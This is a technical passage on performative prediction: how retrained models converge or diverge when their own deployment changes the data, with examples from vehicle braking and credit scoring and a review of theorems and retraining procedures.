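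A controller that brakes when an estimated probability reaches a threshold can produce the same pattern. Suppose a module estimates the probability of a collision in the next two seconds, the car brakes if the estimate is at least ½, and braking always prevents the collision. If the module's estimates are high, the car brakes and the log contains no collisions. A module retrained on that log gives low estimates, so the car no longer brakes and collisions return. Farina and Perdomo describe a similar jump in medicine, where doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold and the treatment changes the outcome.

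Their claim that such a cutoff always makes the distribution map discontinuous seems too strong for a model with few parameters. If the estimates vary widely between situations, raising all of them by 0.01 changes the braking only in the few situations that were just below the cutoff, so the log changes gradually. This variation matters less when the model is very flexible. Such a model fits each situation separately, as in Hardt's argument about input frequencies, so its estimate for each situation can alternate between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

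Graded braking removes the jump, but it may not make retraining converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. Suppose the car brakes in proportion to the estimate θ, and the probability of a collision falls linearly from 1 to 0 as θ rises from 0 to 1. Retraining then turns θ into 1 − θ. The stable point is ½, but a module that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. If full braking prevented only 80% of collisions, retraining would turn θ into 1 − 0.8θ and settle at about 0.56, so better brakes make retraining less stable in this example.

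Alternatively, engineers can give the module the planned braking as an input, as in the predictors that account for the car's own plan. This requires a log with enough examples of the car not braking.

### A simulation of credit scoring

To see how retraining behaves on either side of the theorem's limit, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that predicts which applicants will default. They used records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, with ten features per person. Applicants could change three of these features: their use of credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. When the bank deployed a logistic regression model with weights θ, each applicant shifted these three features by −εθ to lower their predicted risk, but this did not change whether they defaulted.

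The strength of this response, ε, is also the sensitivity in the theorem, since two models move the same applicant to points at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. A penalty on large weights made the loss strongly convex, with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. The smoothness β was at least 2. The guarantee therefore required ε to be below about 0.027. Of the strengths the team tried, only 0.01 was small enough.

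Retraining converged within a few rounds at small feedback strengths, including some above the limit, and diverged at large ones. A variant that took a single gradient step per round also converged at small strengths, even though none of the tested values met its stricter condition. In a version with two features, the models settled close to the performative optimum when feedback was weak and oscillated when it was strong.

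A contraction factor above 1 is poor evidence that retraining will fail. The factor combines the worst case for the loss with the worst case for the data, and the two may never occur together in a real system. The simulation doesn't show how strongly real applicants respond, because the team wrote the response formula themselves. They also treated the dataset as the whole population, which removed the sampling noise that finite logs would add.

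### Neural networks

For neural networks, Mofakhami and colleagues replace the theorem's condition with one on predictions. Retraining converges if

√(Cε) · M/γ < 1.

The symbols ε and γ have new meanings here. The χ² divergence between the data from two models must be at most ε times the mean squared difference between their predictions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the prediction, and half the squared error satisfies this with γ = 1 for any network. M is the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, which for half the squared error is the largest possible prediction error. C limits how rare an input can become. It is enough that no deployment makes any input more than C times rarer than in a fixed base distribution.

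The proof follows the same steps as before, with distances between predictions in place of distances between parameters. It needs the set of available predictors to be convex, so that the average of any two is also available. The set of networks of a fixed size generally isn't convex, so the paper proves a weaker result for them, under squared error. If the network can approximate the best predictor to within an error κ, and the quantity above is less than ½, retraining reaches a neighbourhood of a stable predictor, and this neighbourhood shrinks as κ does.

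The experiment used a network with six hidden units on the same credit dataset. The bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk, and a rejected applicant redraws the features that are easy to change. The result for networks guarantees convergence when δ is above 0.67, and retraining did converge at 0.7 and 0.9. But at δ = 0.9 every applicant has at least a 90% chance of rejection whatever the model predicts, so the guarantee covers a case where the model has little effect on who is rejected.

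A hypothetical distance estimator shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose estimates and true distances range from 0 to 100 metres, so that M = 100, and C = 1, the most favourable value. The condition then requires ε to be below 0.0001. If a new module raises every estimate by one metre, the χ² divergence between the old and new distributions of true distances must therefore stay below 0.0001. For a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 20 metres, this allows the mean to move by only about 20 centimetres. A car that brakes according to the estimates could easily shift the mean by more than that, and retraining might still converge.

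Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tighten these results in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. They measure differences between predictors on the data the deployed model produces instead of on a fixed base distribution. This removes C from the condition, which becomes √ε · M/γ < 1. They also prove that this rate is the best possible for ordinary retraining under their assumptions, as is the original rate, ρᵗ. A better guarantee would therefore need a different procedure or further assumptions about the system.

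Hardt assumes that the mean answer for each input is a fixed part plus b times the deployed prediction. If the model class is flexible enough to fit this mean, the loss is squared and no inputs are missing, then retraining converges whenever b is strictly between −1 and 1. For any other b, it converges only if it starts at a stable point. This criterion is exact for feedback through the answer channel, whereas the contraction factor gives only an upper bound.

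### When the contraction factor reaches 1

If ordinary retraining fails, another method might still find the stable point, but probably no efficient method works for every system. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard once the contraction factor is slightly above 1.

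PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The standard illustration is a huge map of one-way roads on which every town has at most one road in and one road out. A route that starts from a town with a road out but none in must end somewhere, but following it could take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it could be used to solve every problem in the class efficiently. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player in a game gains by changing alone.

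The link to retraining is short. Take the loss ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, and let deploying θ always produce the single data point z = g(θ). The best fit to z is θ = z, so the retraining map is g itself. Now take any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and define

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. The fixed points of g are the same as those of T. But g barely moves anything, so ρ is only just above 1. Since g(θ) − θ is λ times T(θ) − θ, finding a fixed point of g to within an error e gives one of T to within e/λ. If λ is small, e must be small as well, and for this reason the point at which the problem becomes hard depends on the accuracy required. For an accuracy of 0.001, the paper's hard cases include contraction factors of about 1.07.

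The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a distribution that shifts linearly with θ. The difficulty comes from limits on the parameters. Without them, the retraining map would be linear, and its stable point could be found by solving a set of linear equations. In the hard cases, each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, so one has to work out which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of combinations doubles with every added parameter.

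Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on any assumption about PPAD. If a method can learn about the system only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining returns, in the worst case the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The boundary is not exactly at 1, because the same paper gives an efficient method for factors above 1 by a tiny margin, which shrinks with the fourth power of the required accuracy. At exactly 1, Farina and Perdomo can find a single stable model from finite data if the parameters stay in a closed, bounded range. The parameters in the earlier example, θ_{t+1} = 1 + θ_t, do not stay in such a range.

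The hardness result means that no general-purpose search is guaranteed to find a stable model once feedback is strong, but it doesn't establish whether a particular module is one of the hard cases. If the module has a single parameter limited to an interval and the retraining map is continuous, repeatedly halving the interval always finds a stable point. For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by accepting a stable mixture, which is a random choice among several models such that no single model would do better than the mixture on the data the mixture produces.

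### The slope test in the scalar loop

The scalar loop satisfies none of the theorem's assumptions as stated. The gradient of (x − θs)² grows with the square of the reading, so no finite β exists. When the reading is zero, the loss does not depend on θ, so γ is zero for that data point. The state variance grows without limit as the loop gain approaches 0 or 2, so no finite ε covers all the models.

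The **slope test** uses the slope r of the retraining map G at the stable point. Each retraining multiplies a small deviation from that point by roughly r. Deviations shrink if r is between −1 and 1, and they alternate in sign if r is negative. For a model with several parameters, the slope is a matrix of derivatives, and every eigenvalue must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. Hardt proves that for linear retraining maps this condition is necessary and sufficient for convergence from every starting point. For nonlinear maps, the test applies only near the stable point. Engineers who do not have a formula for G must estimate the slope from deployments.

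In the scalar loop, differentiating G(θ) = (1 + m²)/(1 + 2m), with m = kθ, gives

G′(θ) = (k/2) · (1 − 5/(1 + 2m)²).

At k = 1.5 the stable point has m = 1, so the slope is 0.75 × (1 − 5/9) = 1/3. Near the stable point, each retraining should therefore remove about two thirds of the remaining error. At k = 1.8 the stable point is θ = 0.781 and the slope is 0.59, so convergence is slower. The table shows the retrained models for these two gains and for k = 2.2.

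| Retraining | k = 1.5 | k = 1.8 | k = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.4545 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.654 | 0.707 | 0.801 |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.739 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.665 | 0.757 | 0.999 (loop unstable) |
| Stable point | 0.667 | 0.781 | none |
| Slope there | 0.33 | 0.59 | – |

At k = 1.5, the first retraining removes three quarters of the error, and each later one removes about two thirds of the remaining error, as expected from the slope. Reducing a small error a hundredfold takes about five rounds at k = 1.5 and about nine at k = 1.8.

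The slope at the stable point does not determine what happens far from it. At k = 1.5 the slope near θ = 0 is −3, so retraining moves two models with very small weights further apart. Retraining still converges in this example. From any starting model that keeps the loop stable, the first retraining gives a weight between 0.62 and 1, and the slope throughout that interval is between 0.29 and 0.52. A team with a large network could not check the whole range this way.

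With k = 2.2, the controller overcorrects even with perfect sensing. If the module reported the exact position, the cart would overshoot the line by 1.2 times its original distance, and its swings would grow. The loop is stable at first only because the module shrinks each reading by more than half. At θ = 0.4545, the loop gain is 1 and the state variance is 2, just as at the stable point for k = 1.5. But retraining on the resulting log gives θ = 0.667, which raises the loop gain to 1.47 and the variance to 4.0. The next two retrainings raise the variance to 9.8 and then to about 708. The fourth raises the loop gain to 2.20, beyond the limit of 2, and the cart's swings grow without bound.

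Engineers would get little warning from the parameters alone. Their successive changes are 0.21, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09, which could be mistaken for slow convergence. The slope of the retraining map at the stable point also stays below 1 until the stable point disappears. As k rises towards 2, the slope rises only to 0.8, while the loop gain at the stable point approaches 2. The retraining map remains well behaved up to the edge of the range in which the control loop works, and the stable point disappears by moving out of that range. Engineers therefore have to check, before each deployment, that the controller is still stable with the new module, as well as whether retraining converges.

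## Measuring the feedback and waiting for the loop to settle

Without a formula for the retraining map, engineers have to estimate the slope for the slope test from the models they deployed and the models they refitted on the resulting logs. Hardt shows that if the map is linear, two retrainings are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. The calculation is correct only if the surroundings stay the same between the logs and each log shows the full response to its model, which it may not if the response is slow.

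### Estimating feedback from two retrainings

Suppose that a model has one parameter, and that retraining after deploying θ returns

G(θ) = a + bθ.

The constant a comes from the part of the data that does not respond to the model. The **feedback coefficient** b is the amount by which the refitted parameter changes when the deployed parameter changes by 1. Engineers deploy θ_0 and retrain to get θ_1, then deploy θ_1 and retrain to get θ_2. Subtracting θ_1 = a + bθ_0 from θ_2 = a + bθ_1 removes a and leaves

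θ_2 − θ_1 = b(θ_1 − θ_0).

The ratio of the two successive changes is therefore b. The constant is a = θ_1 − bθ_0, and the stable point is a/(1 − b), provided b is not 1.

In the coin example, the successive models were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.248. The changes were 0.04 and 0.008, so b = 0.2 and a = 0.20, and the stable point is 0.20/0.8 = 0.25. Engineers could deploy 0.25 and skip the remaining rounds.

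The method also works when retraining diverges. In the earlier example with too much feedback, the parameter went from −0.9 to −0.8 and then −0.6. The ratio of successive changes is 2, which gives a = 1 and a stable point of 1/(1 − 2) = −1. Retraining would still be unsafe after deploying −1, because each round would double any small deviation from it.

If the training loss includes a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the ratio equals b/(1 + δ), and multiplying it by 1 + δ recovers b.

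For a neural network, Hardt's formula compares predictions instead of weights. Engineers run all three models on one fixed set of images and record, for each image i, the first change in the prediction, Δ_0(i), and the second, Δ_1(i). Then

b = Σ Δ_1(i)Δ_0(i) / Σ Δ_0(i)².

If the feedback differs between images, this number is an average that gives more weight to images whose predictions changed more in the first retraining, so it can hide divergence. For example, if half the images have no feedback, the other half have a coefficient of 1.2, and all the predictions change equally at first, the formula gives 0.6 even though the predictions for half the images are diverging. Hardt therefore also gives a version that calculates Δ_1(i)/Δ_0(i) separately for each image, which is more informative but noisier. Part of the noise comes from training, because networks trained on the same log with different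 random seeds give slightly different predictions.

When several parameters influence one another, b becomes a matrix. Engineers then need as many independent changes as there are parameters, plus one more retraining to find a. Ordinary retraining tends not to produce enough independent changes, because after a few rounds the parameters move mostly in the direction that converges most slowly.

### The ratios in the scalar loop

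The retraining map of the scalar loop is curved, so the ratio depends on where engineers measure it. Like the earlier table of retrained models, this table uses k = 1.5 and a first model of 0.5. Its last column gives the standard error of each ratio, assuming every log contains 222,000 independent frames.

| Change in θ | Next change in θ | Ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1250 | 0.0285 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
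| 0.0285 | 0.0088 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.0088 | 0.0029 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The ratios approach 1/3, the slope of the map at the stable point. The first ratio is too low because it covers a wide interval in which the map is flatter on average. A ratio that changes from round to round is a sign of curvature, drift or delay, but the ratios alone are not enough to tell which.

The standard errors come from the usual formula for a fitted slope. Near the stable point, the readings have variance 3, and the best fit leaves an error of variance 0.667. With n independent frames, the standard error of the fitted θ is

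√(0.667/(3n)).

Setting this to 0.001 gives n ≈ 222,000. If frames must be one second apart to be roughly independent, each log takes about 62 hours of driving.

A standard error of 0.001 is small compared with θ, but the ratio divides one change in θ by the previous change. Two refitted models contribute to the ratio's error, so its standard error is about 0.001 × √2 divided by the previous change. As retraining converges, the changes shrink and the ratio becomes harder to measure. The third ratio is the closest to the true slope, but its standard error is half its value. Measuring it as precisely as the first ratio would take about 200 times as many frames.

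Engineers can measure the feedback more efficiently by deliberately making a large change. They can deploy one model on each side of the current one, refit on the log from each, and divide the difference between the refitted models by the difference between the deployed ones. A wider gap between the deployed models reduces the noise but averages the slope over a longer stretch of the curve. The gap must also be small enough for both models to keep the loop stable.

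Either way, the result is a local slope. Some safety guarantees require the sensitivity ε, which is a worst case over all pairs of models, so a local slope is not enough for them.

### Separating drift from feedback

Suppose the coin's base effect rises from 0.20 to 0.21 between the two logs, for reasons unrelated to the model. The first retraining still gives 0.24, but the second gives 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.258. The ratio is now 0.018/0.04 = 0.45, more than twice the true coefficient. If the base effect had fallen by 0.01 instead, the ratio would have been −0.05, and the feedback would have appeared negative. Similarly, in Hardt's general formula, if the constant part changes by g, the ratio becomes b + g/Δ, where Δ is the first change in the model, so drift distorts the ratio most when the model is nearly stable.

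Engineers can check for drift by deploying the same model for two consecutive periods and refitting after each. If the feedback has settled, the two refitted models match apart from sampling noise, so a larger difference points to drift. A better method is to split the fleet, with half the cars running one model and half running another during the same weeks. Both halves then encounter the same weather and the same new scooters, so drift shifts both refitted models equally and cancels when engineers subtract one from the other. This fails if cars in one half affect the traffic that the other half encounters.

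Drift also changes what retraining can achieve. In the mixture model of Lee and Zrnic, with an outside share of α, each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most q = (1 − α)ρ. If the stable point then moves by Δ every round, the distance after each round is at most q times the previous distance plus Δ, so in the long run retraining stays within

Δ/(1 − q)

of the moving target. With q = 0.2 this is 1.25Δ, and with q = 0.9 it is 10Δ.

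Feedback also affects how far the stable point moves. For a constant outside share, Lee and Zrnic prove that

Δ ≤ (β/γ) · α · W₁(P_t, P_{t+1}) / (1 − q),

where the earth mover's distance W₁ measures how far the outside data moved in one round. The factor 1/(1 − q) therefore enters twice. At q = 0.9, the bound on the tracking error is 100 times what it would be for the same drift without feedback, although a real system may do much better than the bound.

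The experiment used credit records for 30,000 people and an invented formula for how applicants respond to the model. When the outside part jumped at random every round, retraining performed best if the outside share shrank quickly. Retraining did better with a larger outside share when the outside part stayed fixed, because that kept the data more stable.

If the surroundings drift steadily, retraining twice as often halves the movement per round and so roughly halves the lag. But it also halves the length of each log, which raises the sampling error by a factor of about 1.4. Past some point, shortening the interval adds more error from sampling than it removes from lag.

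### Confidence intervals for retrained models

The usual standard error covers only the sampling noise in the latest log. In a feedback loop, errors in earlier models also matter, because they changed the data in that log. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out the combined error for repeated retraining, and Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also titled *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, extended the analysis. With one parameter and n examples per log, the variance of the model after round t is approximately V_t/n, where

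V_{t+1} = r²V_t + S.

The slope of the retraining map at the current model is r, and S is the variance contributed by the latest log. Retraining multiplies the inherited error by r, so it multiplies that error's variance by r². If r and S are constant, the variance V_t approaches S/(1 − r²). Compared with a slope of zero, a slope of 1/3 raises the standard error by 6%, and a slope of 0.9 more than doubles it.

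Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market where the deployed model changes the mix of borrowers. They ran 10,000 repetitions with a slope of about 0.57 near the stable point. Nominal 95% intervals contained the target value in 88.8% of runs when they ignored inherited error and in 94.7% when they included it. The formula predicts this shortfall, since a slope of 0.57 makes the true standard error about 22% larger than the usual one. In three other settings, including one where a language model system learned to choose between fast and slow answers, the slope was at most 0.13 and the correction made almost no difference.

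Stopping after one retraining caused a larger error. In the lending market with strong feedback, the interval around the first retrained model contained the stable point in only 4% of runs. The interval was accurate for the model that one retraining would produce from unlimited data, but that model was not the stable point.

To calculate the correction, engineers need the slope, which both teams estimate by deploying slightly altered models, one for each parameter, and fitting a model of how the data change. As in the scalar loop, small alterations make the estimate noisy and large ones bias it. The method suits policies with a few parameters, such as a tax rate or a credit cutoff. Nobody can deploy a separate version of a network for each of its millions of weights, but a team might vary a few quantities that matter to the controller, such as an overall scale and offset for the distance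 estimates.

An interval for the stable point must also allow for incomplete convergence. After t rounds, even a model fitted to unlimited data may be as far from the stable point as ρᵗ times the initial distance, so both papers widen the interval by that amount. The extra width soon becomes negligible, but calculating it requires a proven contraction factor ρ below 1. A slope estimated near the current model doesn't establish that bound, so engineers without a proof can state an interval for the next retrained model but not for the stable point.

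The theory also assumes that the examples in a log are independent draws, but consecutive frames from one drive are not. If a team calculates the error from the raw number of frames, its interval will usually be too narrow. Treating each drive as one unit would be safer. When reliable labels are scarce, both papers offer a way to combine a few reliably labelled examples with many labelled by another model. A fleet with laser scanners on only some of its cars could use this method.

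### When the response takes time

The distribution map depends only on the current model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, but data from a physical loop also depend on earlier models for some time after an update. Immediately after an update, the cart in the scalar loop is still where the old module's corrections put it. This effect lasts a few time steps, and engineers can remove it by discarding the start of each log. Other road users may take weeks to get used to a car that brakes differently, which is too long a period to discard.

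Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next data distribution from the current distribution d and the deployed model θ:

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

They require that for any two distributions and any two models,

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε[W₁(d, d′) + ‖θ − θ′‖], with ε < 1.

If engineers keep deploying the same model, each round shrinks the influence of the starting distribution by at least a factor of ε. The data settle into a distribution that depends only on the model, and this distribution replaces D(θ).

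Retraining every round converges under a stricter condition. Consider two copies of the system with different data and different models, and add the distance between the data to the distance between the models. After one round, the data are at most ε times this total apart. Refitting puts the new models at most β/γ times the new data distance apart, by the argument behind the original convergence theorem. The new total is therefore at most ε(1 + β/γ) times the old one, and retraining converges if

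ε < 1/(1 + β/γ).

For a loss with β = γ, the limit is ½, whereas the memoryless theory allows any ε below 1.

Brown and colleagues give an example in which this limit is exact. The loss is (y − θ)², and the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the current outcome and θ is the model's parameter. If the model is retrained every round, each change in θ is 2ε times the previous one, so retraining diverges when ε exceeds ½. Waiting for the outcome to settle before retraining does not prevent this. With ε = 0.6, raising θ by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first round but eventually by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. An engineer who measured the response after one round would wrongly conclude that the feedback was weak enough, because 0.6 is below the limit of 1 but the settled response is above it.

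### How often to retrain

Brown and colleagues compare retraining every round with a delayed schedule that keeps each model in place until the data have nearly settled. Retraining every round takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/e) to come within a distance e of equilibrium. Their bound for the delayed schedule grows as the square of log(1/e), because each retraining is followed by a wait, but this schedule can need fewer retrainings. They also study a population of k groups, in which some groups react to the current model and others to models up to k − 1 rounds old. For this population, both schedules take a similar number of rounds, and waiting k rounds between retrainings reduces the amount of training.

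Another of their transition maps makes the choice easy to calculate. In each round, a share h of the population responds to the new model and the rest continue as before:

d_t = (1 − h)d_{t−1} + hD(θ_t).

A staged software release has the same effect if a random tenth of the fleet installs the latest module each week, with h = 0.1. Suppose that the settled response is linear with coefficient b, and that the model simply predicts the average outcome. Retraining every round then gives

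θ_{t+1} = ha + (1 − h + hb)θ_t.

With h = 0.1 and b = 0.2, successive changes have a ratio of 0.92, so someone using the two-step method would mistake a slow response for strong feedback. The method still estimates the stable point correctly, because ha/(1 − 0.92) = a/(1 − b). Retraining every round takes 56 rounds to reduce an error a hundredfold. Waiting 22 rounds after each retraining, by which point the response is about 90% complete, takes 88 rounds but only four retrainings.

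Waiting before retraining can be harmful when the feedback coefficient is negative. In the earlier example of graded braking, b was −1 and retraining alternated forever between two models. If only a tenth of the fleet changes each week and engineers retrain weekly on data from the whole fleet, the factor becomes 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the module settles at the stable point of ½ because the cars still running older modules damp the oscillation. If the engineers instead waited for the whole fleet to update before each retraining, the oscillation would return.

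Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, study a learner that updates even more often, taking one small training step after every data point and deploying the result immediately. Each data point depends on the previous one and on the current model, so the data form a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change as the model learns. This resembles a control loop more closely than Brown and colleagues' model does, because a cart's next position depends on its last position and on the module's estimate.

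Each training step is biased because the newest data point still partly reflects older models. Holding the model fixed until the chain settles would remove the bias, but Li and Wai prove that this is unnecessary if several conditions hold. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, and the settled distribution must not be too sensitive to changes in the model. For any fixed model, the influence of the chain's starting point must fade quickly enough, and the chain's transition probabilities must change smoothly with the model. The noise in the training steps must also stay within a single bound for all possible data points. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the model then changes slowly enough for the chain to stay close to its settled distribution, and the model's average squared distance from the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps.

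The scalar loop does not meet these conditions, because the noise in its training steps is unbounded. Even where the result applies, continuous updates are a poor fit for a vehicle, because engineers cannot check the controller's stability after every frame.

These results require the response to settle and to be weak enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, also by Farina and Perdomo, drops both requirements by using a weaker definition of stability. The data at each round may depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models, and may also drift. A sequence of models is performatively stable if its average loss is no higher than that of any fixed model on the same data, apart from a gap that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. If the loss is bounded, every no-regret learning algorithm produces such a sequence, on average over the random data.

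With the cutoff controller, the alternating predictions of 0 and 1 are wrong every time, so their average squared error is 1. A constant prediction of ½ would have had an error of ¼ on the same outcomes, so the alternating sequence is not stable by this definition. Refitting on all past outcomes brings the prediction close to ½.

The models in a stable sequence may keep changing forever, so engineers may never be able to stop retraining. The comparison also holds the recorded data fixed, although a different model would have produced different data. The guarantee does not cover a loop whose swings grow without limit, because its loss is unbounded.

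## Choosing a retraining procedure

Engineers who have estimated the feedback coefficient b can use it to choose a retraining procedure. The default is to refit fully on the newest log. If the retraining map is linear, this converges only when b is between −1 and 1. When b is −1 or lower, successive models alternate without settling, and when b is above 1, they move steadily away from the stable point. Making smaller updates or including older data can damp the oscillation, but when b is above 1 these changes only slow the divergence.

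The table compares four procedures for a model that predicts a single number under squared loss. Each entry is the factor by which each round, in later rounds, multiplies the model's distance from that procedure's fixed point, so an entry below 1 means the procedure converges.

| Procedure | b = −1.5 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.9 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refit on the newest log | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
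| Move halfway to the full refit | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Refit on the two latest logs | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Refit with a penalty equal to the squared prediction | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Only the penalty copes with b = 1.5, and it does so by settling on a different model.

### Taking smaller steps

A full refit trains the model on each log until the loss stops falling. A **gradient step** calculates the average gradient g of the loss on the newest log and replaces θ with θ − ηg, where η is the step size. For half the squared error of a single predicted number, g equals θ − G(θ), so the step moves the model a fraction η of the way to the full refit and multiplies its distance from the stable point by 1 − η(1 − b). In the earlier example of graded braking, b was −1 and full refits alternated between 0.2 and 0.8. A single step with η = ½ moves the model from 0.2 to the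 stable point, ½.

Further steps on the same log bring the model closer to the full refit. With η = 0.1, seven steps cover about half the distance and 44 steps cover 99% of it. The amount of training per release therefore controls the damping. A team that briefly fine-tunes the deployed weights on each new log is using a damped procedure, though it may not intend to.

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, proved that gradient steps on unlimited data converge whenever the contraction factor ρ is below 1, the same limit as for full refits, provided that the gradient also changes smoothly with the parameters. For the coin, their recommended step size is 0.19, and shrinking the error 500-fold takes 17 steps, compared with four full refits. They also showed that once ρ reaches 1, there are systems in which gradient steps fail for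 every step size. The theory doesn't account for damping because the sensitivity ε measures only how far the data move, not whether the movement pushes the next model back or further in the same direction.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short argument for why the steps work even though the data keep changing. They compare the gradient on the current data with the gradient on the data that the stable model would produce. The two differ by at most εβ times the distance to the stable point, and the second has a size of at least γ times that distance. If εβ is smaller than γ, the difference is too small to turn the step away from the stable point, and it vanishes as the model gets closer.

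With finite data, engineers must decide how many examples to use before each deployment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules:

- **Greedy deployment** takes one gradient step after every example and deploys the result at once.
- **Lazy deployment** takes many steps, each on a new example from the same deployed model, before it releases the next one.

With greedy deployment, the average squared distance from the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k examples, as it does with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on fixed data, but γ − εβ, or γ(1 − ρ), replaces the curvature γ. The bound on the number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as 1/(1 − ρ)², so at ρ = 0.9 it is about 100 times the bound without feedback.

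Lazy deployment approximates a series of full refits. If the number of examples collected between release k − 1 and release k grows as k^α, the squared distance to the stable point falls roughly as 1/k^α. Reaching a squared distance of e takes about (1/e)^(1/α) releases and (1/e)^((α+1)/α) examples. For e = 0.0001, ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs 10,000 releases and 10,000 examples, while lazy deployment with α = 2 needs 100 releases and a million examples.

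In simulations, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. One test used the credit-scoring simulation from the original paper with a feedback strength of 100, although the guarantee covers only strengths up to about 0.01. Lazy deployment did clearly better in this test, and its advantage was larger when the logs grew faster. The step sizes were tuned by trial and error for this test, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

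Lazy deployment is the fairly clear choice for a vehicle fleet, because frames are easy to collect and every release needs a safety check. Greedy deployment makes more sense in a simulator, where releasing a model takes no effort. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Drusvyatskiy and Xiao proved convergence for a range of other training methods, including one that clips large gradients and one that penalises the distance from the previous model.

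### Blending old and new logs

Khorsandi and colleagues study refitting on weighted combinations of past logs. Blending does not change the stable points. Once every log in the blend comes from the same model, the blend is identical to the newest log, so a model that is unchanged by refitting on one is also unchanged by refitting on the other.

For neural networks, retraining on an equal blend of the two latest logs has a looser convergence condition than retraining on the newest log alone. √ε · M/γ must be below 2/√3, or about 1.155, instead of below 1. This condition applies when deployment doesn't make any input much rarer. There are also convergence proofs for averages over more logs, but two logs give the loosest condition so far.

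The lemma behind this result seems too strong, however. Suppose that the outcome is +1 or −1 with mean 1.1θ, and that engineers keep the prediction θ between −0.02 and 0.02. The quantity is then about 1.12, so by the lemma successive changes in the model should shrink. But the blended refit is

θ_{t+1} = 0.55(θ_t + θ_{t−1}),

and near zero its changes grow by about 7% per round until the prediction reaches its limit. For linear maps, blending two logs works when b is between −2 and 1, while refitting on the newest log works only between −1 and 1. The gain is entirely on the oscillating side. When b lies between −½ and 1, blending makes retraining slower, except at b = 0.

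The same paper proves a limit on what any blend can achieve. Under the assumptions of the original convergence theorem, the error after t rounds can be as large as roughly ρᵗ for refits on the newest log, and roughly (ρ/2)ᵗ for the best choice of weights. With ρ = 0.8, reducing the error a hundredfold takes up to 21 rounds with the newest log alone, and no blend can guarantee it in fewer than about five. The proof constructs a system with many parameters in which each deployment reveals only one more, so no weighting of the logs can supply information about those still hidden. Penalising the distance from the previous model does not remove this limit.

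In a simulation of credit scoring, blending did speed up retraining. The study measured how much a model's loss changed between the data from before and after its deployment, averaged over 500 runs. Going from one log to two nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds. Using four logs, half of all logs or all of them reduced it further, but by less each time, while training time and memory grew in proportion to the number of logs. The benefit probably depends on the simulation's feedback, in which rejected applicants redraw some of their features. This weakens the pattern the model relied on and tends to make refits overshoot.

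### Adding a penalty

Engineers usually add a penalty on large weights or predictions, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt shows that it also controls feedback, even with unlimited data. Suppose that the mean answer for each input is s + bf_t, where s does not depend on the model and f_t is the deployed prediction. Training minimises the average of

(f − y)² + δf²,

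where δ is the strength of the penalty. For each input, the best f is the mean answer divided by 1 + δ, so

f_{t+1} = (s + bf_t)/(1 + δ).

Each round now multiplies the error by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every starting point if and only if |b| is below 1 + δ. If b is positive, δ = 2b is enough, however strong the feedback.

The penalty biases the prediction, which settles at the mean outcome divided by 1 + δ. In the earlier example, where deploying θ produces the outcome 1 + 2θ, ordinary retraining moves away from its stable point of −1. With δ = 4, retraining settles at θ = 1/3, where the outcome is 5/3, five times the prediction. Hardt gives a formula that recovers the unpenalised stable point from the penalised one. In this case it returns −1, but retraining from there without the penalty would still be unsafe.

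Hardt responds that the penalty preserves the direction of the signal but not its size. When b is the same for every input, the settled predictions rank the inputs in the same order as s. When outcomes reinforce the prediction, engineers can also rescale the whole prediction function to a fixed size after every refit, and its direction then converges to that of s from almost any starting point. A planner that uses a learned score only to pick the best of several paths may need only the direction. A braking controller needs a distance in metres, so a prediction shrunk to a fifth of the correct value is not acceptable.

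A penalty of δ(f − r)², where r is a trusted reference such as an estimate from the car's geometry, would suit such a module better. The error still shrinks by a factor of b/(1 + δ) per round, but the penalty pulls predictions towards r instead of zero, so the bias is small wherever the reference is good.

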